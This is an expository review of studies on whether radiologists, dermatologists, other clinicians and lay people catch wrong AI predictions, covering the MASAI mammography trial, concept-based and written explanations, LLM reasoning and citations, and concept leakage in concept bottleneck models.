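The harm a software error does depends partly on when the radiologist sees the software's output. Some software shows its marks while the first reader is still searching. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with such help were more accurate, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the marks are in the right places, but it could make a cancer elsewhere easier to miss. CAD was supposed to avoid that risk by showing its marks only after the radiologist had finished searching.

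Software can also act as an independent second reader, whose assessment a person sees only if it differs from the first reader's. The first reader has already given her opinion, so she can't be reassured when the software flags nothing. If she recommends recalling a patient and the software doesn't, the case goes to arbitration. The arbitrator may still defer to the software, and nobody looks again at a cancer that both have missed.

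In a third arrangement, the software reads first and a person checks its work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared this with having a radiologist read first. Four second readers reviewed mammograms from 220 women, about half annotated by an AI and half by a radiologist. They could keep, delete or add annotations. For half the cases, they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI.

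Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a first reader's mistake when the first reader was an AI rather than a person. They corrected 19.1% of mistakes when they knew who had made them, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. This is good evidence that radiologists don't always defer to a machine. They had all seen a summary of the AI's performance and common mistakes beforehand, which may have helped.

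But the second readers were better at dismissing false alarms than at finding missed cancers. Across human and AI first readers, they corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). A radiologist can check a false alarm by looking at the annotated spot, but she has to search the image again to find a missed cancer. The extra scrutiny of the AI also applied mainly to its false alarms. The AI raised so many false alarms that the final decisions were less accurate when it read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%).

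### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that modern AI can improve breast screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to a procedure with AI. In the AI procedure, as Conti, Capetti and colleagues describe it in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists looked at the images first without the software's marks and then with them.

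*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarizes the published final results of the MASAI trial. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, about 29% more than the 5.0 found with standard double reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. That gain in detection is far larger than the old CAD systems achieved in everyday practice. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups.

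Finding more cancers is less useful if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The earlier analysis raised this concern because it found 60 cancers in situ in the AI group and 38 in the control group. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result established that the AI procedure was not meaningfully worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

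These results are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from having two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms. The trial also didn't follow women long enough to measure deaths from breast cancer, and it didn't measure how many of the extra cancers it found were harmless.

The trial also didn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. Some of the cancers they found may have had low scores or no marks, and some of the interval cancers may have been visible to a radiologist with no prior expectations. To find out, researchers would need to know which cancers the software missed and how many of those the same radiologists would have found without it. A screening program could save many lives with AI even if its radiologists rarely corrected it, but a fault in the software could then go unnoticed for some time.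 Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, warns that even experienced colleagues may overlook a change in the AI's performance after a software update. She recommends that hospitals regularly test their systems on a separate set of cases.

### A baseline for concept-level explanations

In all of these studies, the software gave radiologists a location, a score or a category, but never a reason they could check, such as a mass having a spiky margin or specks of calcium forming a cluster. The results therefore show how well experts catch errors without concept-level explanations. They don't show whether such explanations would help, but they suggest where to look for a benefit.

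Concepts seem most likely to help with false marks. Radiologists often miss a cancer because they see it and judge it harmless, and a mark alone does little to change that judgment. A label such as "spiky margin" at least gives them a reason to reconsider. It also gives them a feature to check, though it could lead them to see spikes that aren't there. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns that a confident algorithm can "make an error more persuasive".

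Missing marks are a harder problem, because software that has detected nothing has no concepts to display. Even if it listed the signs it hadn't found, a radiologist would still have to search the whole breast to check. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the ten readers caught 71% of the cancers the AI missed when they read without it, and 39% when they read with it. An explanation that raised the 39% to 50% would improve on bare marks, but the readers would still have caught more of these cancers without the AI.

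## Experiments that showed people a model's concepts

Very few researchers have compared people who see a prediction and its concepts with people who see only the prediction, and reported the results for wrong predictions separately. Chanda and colleagues did both with clinicians who diagnosed skin lesions, and Bogani and colleagues did both with lay people who judged emails and birds. Other researchers left out the prediction-only group or the separate results, but some of their findings show what experts do with concepts.

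### Clinicians and a list of melanoma signs

Chanda and colleagues ran their reader study in three phases. In the first, clinicians diagnosed lesions without the system's help and chose the features behind each diagnosis from a fixed list. In the second, they saw the system's diagnosis, "melanoma" or "nevus". In the third, they saw the system's diagnosis and the features behind it.

The verdict alone raised clinicians' balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of melanomas and of nevi they got right) from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the signs brought it to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 116 clinicians, 52 did better with the signs than with the verdict alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

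The signs also made clinicians agree with the system slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%, a rise unlikely to be due to chance. When the system was wrong, they agreed with it 63% of the time without the signs and 67.9% with them. That difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 11.

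Although this range includes zero, the clinicians' results are hard to reconcile with a fall of even 5 points in acceptance of wrong advice. In the earlier example of explanations that work as their designers hope, acceptance fell by 20 points, from 45% to 25%.

If the system was right about 80% of the time, as it was on its test images, we can estimate from the agreement figures that clinicians accepted about 81% of its correct verdicts without the signs and 82% with them. That puts their d′ at about 0.5 in both phases, so the small rise in agreement looks like mild deference.

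Even that conclusion is uncertain, because all the clinicians saw the verdicts alone first and the signs last. By the third phase, familiarity with the system could by itself have made them agree with it more. Practice could also have made them better at the task, hiding some harm from the explanations.

Clinicians reported more trust in the system and more confidence in their own diagnoses when they saw the system's signs. Their trust rose more when those signs overlapped with the features they had chosen themselves. But a clinician and a system can both take an air bubble for a black dot, and the overlap then makes the clinician more confident in the mistake.

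### The eye-tracking study

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists while they used an extended version of the system. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 lesions, first with only the system's verdict and then with the signs as well. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

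However, the second phase used the same 16 images as the first. A dermatologist who sees a lesion and the system's verdict for a second time may change her mind even if she is shown no explanation. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the verdicts twice without explanations.

Agreement with the system also rose, from 644 to 658 of the 753 diagnoses in the eye-movement analysis. The effect on wrong advice can be estimated for the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye tracker instead of a webcam, because the analysis covered all 400 of their diagnoses in each phase. Their agreements rose from 342 to 355, and their accuracy rose by 2.3 points, or about 9 diagnoses. Each diagnosis had only two possible answers, so accepting one more right verdict adds one agreement and one correct diagnosis, while accepting one more wrong verdict adds one agreement and removes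 one correct diagnosis. The dermatologists must therefore have accepted about 11 more right verdicts and about 2 more wrong ones. These numbers are small, and the calculation treats balanced accuracy as plain accuracy, but it gives no evidence that the signs helped this group catch errors.

The eye movements show that disagreeing with the system took more work. When dermatologists saw only the system's verdict, their gaze settled on an average of 14.2 points if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. When the screen also showed the signs, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. This fits the view that people save effort by accepting advice. But dermatologists also looked longer at difficult lesions, which probably cause more disagreement.

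### Lay people judging emails and birds

Bogani and colleagues ran the two largest experiments, with 705 people recruited online from the United Kingdom. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people classified birds as Le Conte's sparrows or Savannah sparrows, which look similar. One group worked without help, a second saw only the model's label, and a third saw the label with six concepts, each colored to show whether the model had detected it. A fourth group saw the same concepts and could switch them on or off to see whether the label changed. No one was told during the task whether their answers were right.

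On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw the concepts but couldn't edit them were right 68% of the time. On the emails the model got right, the two groups did about equally well, and their overall scores imply that both accepted about 87% of the model's advice. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) was therefore about 1.3 with only the label and about 1.6 with the concepts.

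This is the pattern that advocates of concepts predicted, and no other experiment in this section shows it as clearly.

The result is still fragile. It was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.047), and each person judged only two wrong predictions, from a pool of six. The people who could edit concepts saw the same display, so they should have gained at least as much from it, but their advantage over the label-only group was only a little more than half as large and was not significant.

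People who saw the concepts also did no better on these emails than people who had no AI. Seeing only the AI's label seems to have led people to make mistakes they wouldn't have made alone, and seeing the concepts too mostly prevented this. That would still be valuable, because people who saw the concepts still benefited from the AI on the emails it classified correctly.

A difference in the instructions may matter more. Before they started, people in the concept groups read a definition of each concept and learned which answer it pointed to, for example that an email urging them to open an attachment was more likely to be fraudulent. The label-only group did not get this lesson. The concept groups may have caught more errors because they knew what to look for, even if the model's display for each email added nothing. Adding a group that got the lesson but saw only the labels would have separated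 the effect of the lesson from the effect of the display.

Bogani and colleagues also removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address is a strong sign of fraud that was not among the model's concepts. This made the test of the concepts cleaner, but it took away the kind of outside knowledge that people often use to overrule a model.

With birds, by contrast, nearly all of the improvement came on those the model had identified correctly. Overall, people working alone were right 73% of the time, compared with 79% for those who saw the label and 82% for those who saw the label and concepts. On the birds the model got right, the scores were 74%, 85% and 90%, although the last increase of 5 points could be due to chance. On the birds it got wrong, no group did significantly better than another. People who saw the concepts but couldn't edit them were about as accurate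 as people who saw only the label.

Bogani and colleagues chose birds for the second experiment partly to test whether concepts would help more when they were easier to identify, as a striped chest is compared with the tone of an email. When the advice was wrong, simply displaying the concepts helped less with birds than with emails.

Comparisons with the unaided group are less reliable in the bird experiment. The researchers excluded 209 of 551 people, 196 of whom had failed an attention check. Of these, 130 came from the unaided group and only 9 from the group that could edit concepts. The people who remained in the unaided group may therefore have been unusually attentive.

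### When people edit the concepts

People correct concepts far less thoroughly than the simulation by Koh and colleagues did. In both experiments by Bogani and colleagues, over a third of those who could edit concepts never did. Participants aimed their edits at the model's mistakes but left most of the mistakes in place. As a group, they changed 33% of the bird features that the model had misread and 5% of those it had read correctly. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

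Editing concepts was associated with more accurate answers for birds but not for emails. People identified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

Bogani and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how clear the concepts are and how unsure people feel about the task. Tests of the models suggest another reason. When the researchers gave the email model's predictor the recorded concepts instead of the detected ones, it classified about 93% of test emails correctly, compared with 92.3% for the full model, so correcting every concept would have improved the model's accuracy very little. The remaining errors came from how the predictor weighed the six concepts, or from things the concepts left out.

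The bird model's errors, by contrast, came from misread features, which a user could see and correct. When given the recorded features, its predictor identified all 59 test birds correctly, while the full model identified 81.4% of them. The perfect score is partly an artifact, because the data assign the same features to every bird of a species. For the experiment, however, the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the features by hand.

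If most of the email model's errors didn't come from misread concepts, people can't have caught many of them by finding a false concept and rejecting the label that depended on it. They may instead have caught them because the list, or the lesson before it, prompted them to read the email more carefully.

Leaving out the people who never edited raises the editing group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the label-only group's 79%. Since four in five of the model's predictions were right, about 5 points of this 7-point difference came from birds the model had identified correctly. On the birds the model got wrong, the editors scored 65% and the label-only group about 55%, but this difference was not significant.

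Participants also chose for themselves whether to edit the concepts. Those who did were probably more careful than those who didn't, and might have done better even if they had seen only the label. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out non-editors in the email experiment produced no comparable improvement, so motivation is unlikely to explain everything. But careful people may gain more from looking closely at a bird than from rereading an email.

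A wrong concept might also lead people to reject a correct prediction. In an exploratory analysis of the bird experiment, people who could see the concepts but not edit them were less likely to follow a correct label when more features were misread, with the odds falling by an estimated 28% per feature. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect could be a large fall or a large rise. Misread features seemed to have no such effect on people who could edit the concepts, and the difference between the two groups was just statistically significant. Perhaps people who could correct a misread feature saw that the label stayed the same and stopped worrying about the error.

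### Dermatologists with sliders

Furby and colleagues observed experts editing a model's concepts. Twelve doctors, all consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology, each diagnosed ten images as melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model displayed up to 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider for changing its value. Half of the doctors also saw a saliency map. The model was right on seven of the ten images.

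Seven participants made 93 edits. About half switched a concept from present to absent or the reverse, and others seem to have been attempts to see how the model would respond. Only 14 edits changed the diagnosis. The edited lists were generally at least as accurate as the originals, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the clinicians gave weight to different concepts. If so, correcting a sign that a dermatologist considers important may barely affect the model's diagnosis.

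Clinicians agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they edited a concept and 82% of the others. Since the model was right 70% of the time, Furby and colleagues take the lower figure as evidence that editing helped clinicians trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. But a clinician who agreed with a random 70% of the diagnoses would also match the model's accuracy, while catching errors no better than chance. The clinicians may also have edited concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis.

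The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time and agreed with the original diagnosis 77.5% of the time. These figures imply that they accepted about 90% of the right diagnoses and about half of the wrong ones. That is better than the result in the study of melanoma signs, but the researchers had deliberately chosen two conditions that look different. Everyone in the experiment saw concepts, so it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught without them.

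In a second experiment, Furby and colleagues did include groups that saw no concepts. The 104 participants were lay people who played blackjack with advice from a model. The concepts were facts about the cards, such as the total of the player's hand, so players could check them with certainty. With an accurate model, people who saw its concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only its advice. With a model that the researchers had made less accurate, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%.

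Players who saw concepts also agreed with the model more often, and the researchers didn't report separately what happened when its advice was wrong. Each group had only 13 people. With the less accurate model, players who edited concepts did better than players who had the option but didn't use it. With the more accurate model, players who edited did no better than those who didn't, which led Furby and colleagues to warn that editing can also produce too much trust.

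### Eye tumors and a 42% gain

The 2024 preprint *A Concept-based Interpretable Model for the Diagnosis of Choroid Neoplasias*, by Wu, Liu and colleagues, reported that its model raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 42%. The model uses eye scans to distinguish melanoma from two other tumors of the choroid, the layer of blood vessels behind the retina. Its 103 concepts describe findings such as how quickly a contrast dye fills the tumor. A language model extracted most of the concepts from medical reports, and two senior ophthalmologists checked the list.

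Eight ophthalmologists diagnosed cases with and without the model, two months apart. When using it, they saw the ten highest-scoring concepts and could adjust them. The six junior doctors' accuracy rose from 51.9% to 65.5% with the model. Their F1 score, which combines how many cases of each tumor a doctor finds with how often a diagnosis of that tumor is correct, rose from 38.5% to 54.7%, a relative increase of 42%. The two senior doctors were right 91.4% of the time in both conditions.

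The study compared these doctors with their own unaided work, so the gain includes any benefit they would have got from seeing the model's prediction alone. The juniors also still scored far below the model, whose F1 score was 91.0%. Of the 58 patients in the model's test set, 39 had melanoma. If the doctors judged the same patients, answering "melanoma" every time would have been right 67% of the time, slightly more often than the juniors were with the model's help.

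Wu and colleagues suggest that the concepts could help train junior doctors, who may lack experience in identifying findings and may rely too much on AI. That is plausible, but a doctor who depends on the model to learn what to look for would have trouble noticing when it misreads a scan.

### Ultrasound and endoscopy

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues did include a stage with only the model's predictions in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one trainee doctor in obstetrics estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages. The model explained its estimates by matching parts of each image to parts of earlier scans. Like the bird classifier that Rudin favors, it showed examples instead of named concepts.

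The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 with the model's estimate and 14.3 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation could easily be due to chance. But the researchers analyzed the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which makes it harder to detect a real change in the same ten people.

Clinicians relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own, or ignored it when it was worse, in 65.8% of cases with the estimate alone and 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant difference. With explanations, they ignored a better estimate more than twice as often as they relied on a worse one. Since the model's average error was only 9.4 days, most clinicians would have done better by following it more.

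Individual clinicians' reactions varied widely around these averages. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% with explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it completely in both stages. Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit, but clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to be the ones whose estimates had improved. With this much variation, the averages could change considerably with a different ten clinicians. The task was also unfamiliar, since clinicians don't normally judge a fetus's age by eye.

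The explanations made these clinicians slightly more confident in their estimates but didn't increase their trust in the model. Concepts didn't raise overall trust in the experiments with emails and birds either. People who edited gave lower ratings than the label-only groups for whether the model could outperform a novice. The increase in trust that Chanda and colleagues found is therefore not a general effect of explanations, and it may depend on whether the reasons shown match those an expert would give.

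The evidence for endoscopy consists of doctors' opinions. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) showed five experienced gastroenterologists several explanations of a model that separates normal from abnormal images of the gut. Four of the five liked the idea of receiving explanations. But three disliked heat maps that showed a separate concept, such as "polyp" or "instrument", in each picture, and several thought these contained too much information for clinical use. One doctor wanted no explanations during a procedure. The researchers didn't ask the doctors to diagnose anything, so the study can't show whether concepts would help doctors catch errors.

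Concepts did help the researchers in the same study find a flaw in the model. For some normal images, the model had learned to use a small green display that shows the endoscope's position, which has nothing to do with the health of the gut. The researchers found this by grouping many images according to the concepts the model had used. A doctor looking at one patient's image would have been much less likely to recognize the pattern. Storås and colleagues conclude that these explanations don't yet meet the needs of clinics but can help researchers improve a model.

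### The results side by side

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result on wrong advice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, melanoma signs | 116 clinicians | Verdict alone, then verdict with signs | Accepted 63% without signs, 67.9% with them (not significant) | Same order for everyone |
| Chanda and colleagues, eye tracking | 76 dermatologists | Verdict alone, then verdict with signs | Little change, by a rough estimate for 25 of them | Same images in both phases |
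| Furby and colleagues, skin images | 12 dermatology clinicians | Concepts with or without a saliency map | Accepted about half, by a rough estimate | No group without concepts |
| Furby and colleagues, blackjack | 104 lay people | Advice alone or with concepts | Not reported separately | 13 people per group |
| Bogani and colleagues, emails | 363 lay people | No AI, label, concepts, editable concepts | Right answers: 55% with label, 68% with concepts | Only concept groups learned which cues to look for |
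| Bogani and colleagues, birds | 342 lay people | The same four groups | No significant difference between groups | Editors selected themselves; uneven exclusions |
| Wu and colleagues, eye tumors | 8 ophthalmologists | No AI or concepts | Not reported separately | No prediction-only group |
| Nicolson and colleagues, ultrasound | 10 clinicians | No AI, estimate, estimate with matching examples | Appropriate reliance overall: 65.8%, then 69.2% (not significant) | Few people, who reacted very differently |
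| Storås and colleagues, endoscopy | 5 gastroenterologists | Opinions on several explanations | Not measured | No diagnostic task |

The clearest improvement in how people handled wrong AI advice came from lay people reading emails. The trials with experts are too small or too confounded to show whether concepts help them catch errors. The largest expert trial makes a big improvement unlikely, at least for the system it tested, but its results are consistent with either a small benefit or a small harm.

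A trial that could answer this question would have to be much larger. If concepts lowered the share of wrong verdicts that clinicians accept from 63% to 53%, a trial comparing two separate groups would need about 380 judgments of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It would need more if each clinician's judgments tend to resemble one another. The 12 clinicians in the experiment with sliders made 36 such judgments in total.

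## Whether an explanation gives a wrong prediction away

An explanation can help an expert catch a wrong prediction only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. Kayser and colleagues tested this with chest x-rays. They split the explanations into a better and a poorer half by radiologists' ratings of their factual correctness. Since the advice could also be right or wrong, there were four kinds of case.

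When the advice is wrong, a case is revealing if the explanation is poor and misleading if the explanation is mostly correct. In a revealing case, the model wrongly suggested that a patient had atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the poor explanations helped clinicians notice the mistake. In a misleading case, the model wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs of another patient's lungs, and well-rated explanations led clinicians to agree.

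In the other two kinds of case, the model's advice is correct. A confusing case has a poor explanation. For example, the model correctly identified aspiration (food or fluid in the airways), but clinicians who saw its explanations did worse than those who saw none. A convincing case has a good explanation, as when the model found pneumonia and clinicians readily agreed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is wrong about 300 of 1,000 x-rays. Its explanations are poor for 60% of the wrong predictions and 20% of the right ones, so 180 wrong predictions and 140 right ones come with a poor explanation. A doctor who can recognize a poor explanation should raise her estimate of the chance of error from 30% to 56% when she sees one, and lower it to 18% when the explanation is good. This is sensible on average, but 120 wrong predictions come with good explanations, and she has less reason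 to question those than if she had seen no explanation. If explanations were poor equally often for right and wrong predictions, their quality would not help her spot errors.

### Written rationales and heat maps

Kayser and colleagues studied 85 doctors and students who had learned to read chest x-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 x-rays in four sets of 20. They saw the AI's suggested finding alone, with a saliency map, with a written rationale, or with both. The advice was right 70% of the time. The researchers told participants that a different AI advised on each set, although the same model made all the predictions.

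Across all the x-rays, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with only a written rationale than with a saliency map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. When the advice was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, rationales made them 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than they were with no explanation.

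Rationales also helped when the AI's advice was right but its explanation was poor. People kept accepting the advice in these cases, and they were 6.6 points more accurate with rationales than with saliency maps. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw a rationale and 63.8% otherwise, which looks like deference.

The participants liked rationales best. About 78% ranked them first or second among the four conditions, and participants judged the model with saliency maps 17% less accurate than the one with rationales. This suggests that asking doctors which explanations they find useful is a poor way to choose between them.

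Adding a saliency map seems to have made the rationales easier to judge. In revealing and convincing cases combined, people were 7.1 points more accurate with rationales and a map than with rationales alone, possibly because they could compare the two. If the rationale describes a shadow at the base of the left lung and the map highlights the right shoulder, at least one of them is a bad guide to the prediction. People can make a similar comparison when a list of concepts comes with each feature outlined on the image.

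Kayser and colleagues chose the 80 x-rays so that good and poor explanations were about equally common. The mix could be very different in a clinic, so the net effect of the explanations could be too.

### Flaws in plain view

Even an explanation that looks clearly wrong may not help experts catch a wrong prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read case descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, look at their chest x-rays, and judge whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

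Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. For the biased pneumonia model, the map highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so the map should have made the bias easier to notice.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, 61.7% with biased AI predictions alone, and 63.9% with heat maps added to those predictions. The difference between the last two figures was not significant, and the true effect of the maps could plausibly range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 7. Even a 7-point gain would have restored a little over half of the lost accuracy.

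The clinicians may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnieEurope reports that two-thirds of the participants were unaware that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. To use the heat map, a clinician had to realize that the highlighted bones had influenced the prediction, that bone density reflects age, and that the model was therefore using age as a substitute for signs of pneumonia. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. The heat maps in this experiment showed clinicians that logic, but most of the harm remained.

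With a concept such as "low bone density", the clinician would not have needed the first of those steps. However, a designer would be unlikely to include bone density in a list of signs of pneumonia, and a list of only lung signs would have left out the clue that revealed the model's error.

Heat maps don't seem to add much with ordinary models either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. Adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, but that further increase was not statistically significant.

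Clinicians do react to what an explanation contains, though. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, showed eight clinicians an AI's recommended insulin doses with a list of the factors behind them. In ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but shuffled the list, so that blood sugar readings or earlier injections appeared with the wrong effects. The AI's help then became less beneficial or even harmful, as one would expect when a case is confusing. But the measure of benefit combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so part of the decline may just be lost confidence.

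### Step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists did better with a longer written explanation in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. GPT-4 gave the second group a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and the fourth a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

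The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone, 9.7 points higher than those who saw a list of five diagnoses, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify the model's errors. Their results on wrong advice support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses.

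| What the radiologists saw | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges include cases with both correct and incorrect explanations. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. They gained mainly by following correct diagnoses more often. They also got better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%.

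Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the group with step-by-step reasoning still did best. But when they looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. This second comparison leaves out the cases where the format changed the model's answer, and the format probably mattered most to the radiologists in those cases too.

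Radiologists followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the reasoning was faulty and 90.8% of the time when it was sound. If they had been rejecting diagnoses because of faulty reasoning, we would expect the first figure to be lower than the second. They may have compared the diagnosis with the scan and paid less attention to the reasoning.

These results conflict with those of Kayser and colleagues less than they first seem to. In the x-ray study, rationales did the clearest harm when the advice was wrong but most of the explanation was correct. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning was faulty for all four wrong diagnoses, so the radiologists never saw a mostly correct explanation for wrong advice. They were also specialists in reading scans, unlike the people in the x-ray study. Neither experiment shows that doctors are better at rejecting wrong advice when it comes with written reasons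 than when it comes with little or no explanation.

The list of five diagnoses did much worse, although it showed radiologists the alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list makes people feel it covers every possibility, so they stop looking for others. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this format put a wrong diagnosis first in seven cases, and some of the extra cases may have been hard for the radiologists too. But a list of concepts could also seem complete when it isn't.

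### Citations that seem to support the answer

A language model can also cite sources for its answer. Chanda and colleagues tested 46 physicians with such a model. The physicians rated whether each cited passage supported the model's answer before deciding whether to keep their own answer.

When the physician had been wrong and the model was right, she adopted the model's answer in 76.9% of cases if she thought at least one passage supported it, and in 34.0% if she thought none did. When she had been right and the model was wrong, she kept her own answer in 92.0% of cases if she thought no passage supported the model's answer, but in only 34.8% if she thought at least one did.

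Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. By majority vote, 143 of the model's 168 right answers had a supporting citation, compared with 11 of its 24 wrong ones. An answer without support was therefore much more likely to be wrong than one with support, so a physician's judgment of the citations was useful evidence. But a physician who checked the citations would have found a reason to trust nearly half of the wrong answers.

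Following a supported answer was also reasonable. In 144 decisions, a physician saw support and either she or the model, but not both, had been right. The model was right in 121 of them. By switching to the model's answer, the physicians gained 93 correct answers and lost 15.

The figures on resistance are imprecise because they come from only 23 decisions with perceived support and 25 without. Chanda and colleagues also didn't control which answers had good citations. The physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated the passages more generously. Being persuaded could then be partly a cause of the perceived support rather than a result of it.

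Chanda and colleagues suspect that physicians mistake a passage on the right subject for one that establishes the answer. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the drug is the best choice for the patient. A dermatologist can make the same mistake with a list of concepts, because a harmless mole can have real signs of melanoma.

### How a concept score can carry hidden information

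So far, the problem has been that people trust good explanations of wrong predictions. A concept bottleneck model can produce such explanations because of how it passes on its concept scores. Suppose surgeons often draw an ink mark beside lesions they plan to remove, so ink is more common in training photographs of melanomas. The model has no "ink mark" concept, but developers trained its encoder and predictor together, and the encoder has learned to give signs of melanoma slightly higher scores when ink is present.

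Suppose two lesions both have black dots and radial lines. The screen lists a sign as present if its score is above 0.5. The predictor adds the two scores and returns "melanoma" if the sum is above 1.7. These numbers are invented.

| Photograph | Score for black dots | Score for radial lines | Sum | Signs listed | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ink mark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.90 | Both | Melanoma |
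| Without ink mark | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | Both | Nevus |

The two lists are identical and correct, but the diagnosis depends on the ink. The second result might puzzle a dermatologist, because the listed signs of melanoma don't fit a diagnosis of nevus. She would have no reason to be puzzled by the first. If that lesion is a harmless mole, she can check for both signs, find them, and accept the wrong diagnosis.

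This is concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the model's score for a concept, C is the true value of the concept, Y is the label, and I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. In the example, the true concepts can't distinguish the two lesions because both have both signs. The scores can.

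*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates leakage with artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. A model that used graded scores still predicted the label with high accuracy. When the researchers rounded each score to present or absent, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Rounding would also remove the information about ink in the example, since 0.95 and 0.75 both become 1. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that information may leak even through rounded concepts.

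Developers can test for leakage before they release a model. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it as any accuracy above the best a predictor could achieve from the true concepts. Another test is to shuffle the concepts, after which a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance, or 10% on a task with ten categories. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a model that learns its concepts without human labels failed this test badly, while a newer design showed no sign of leakage.

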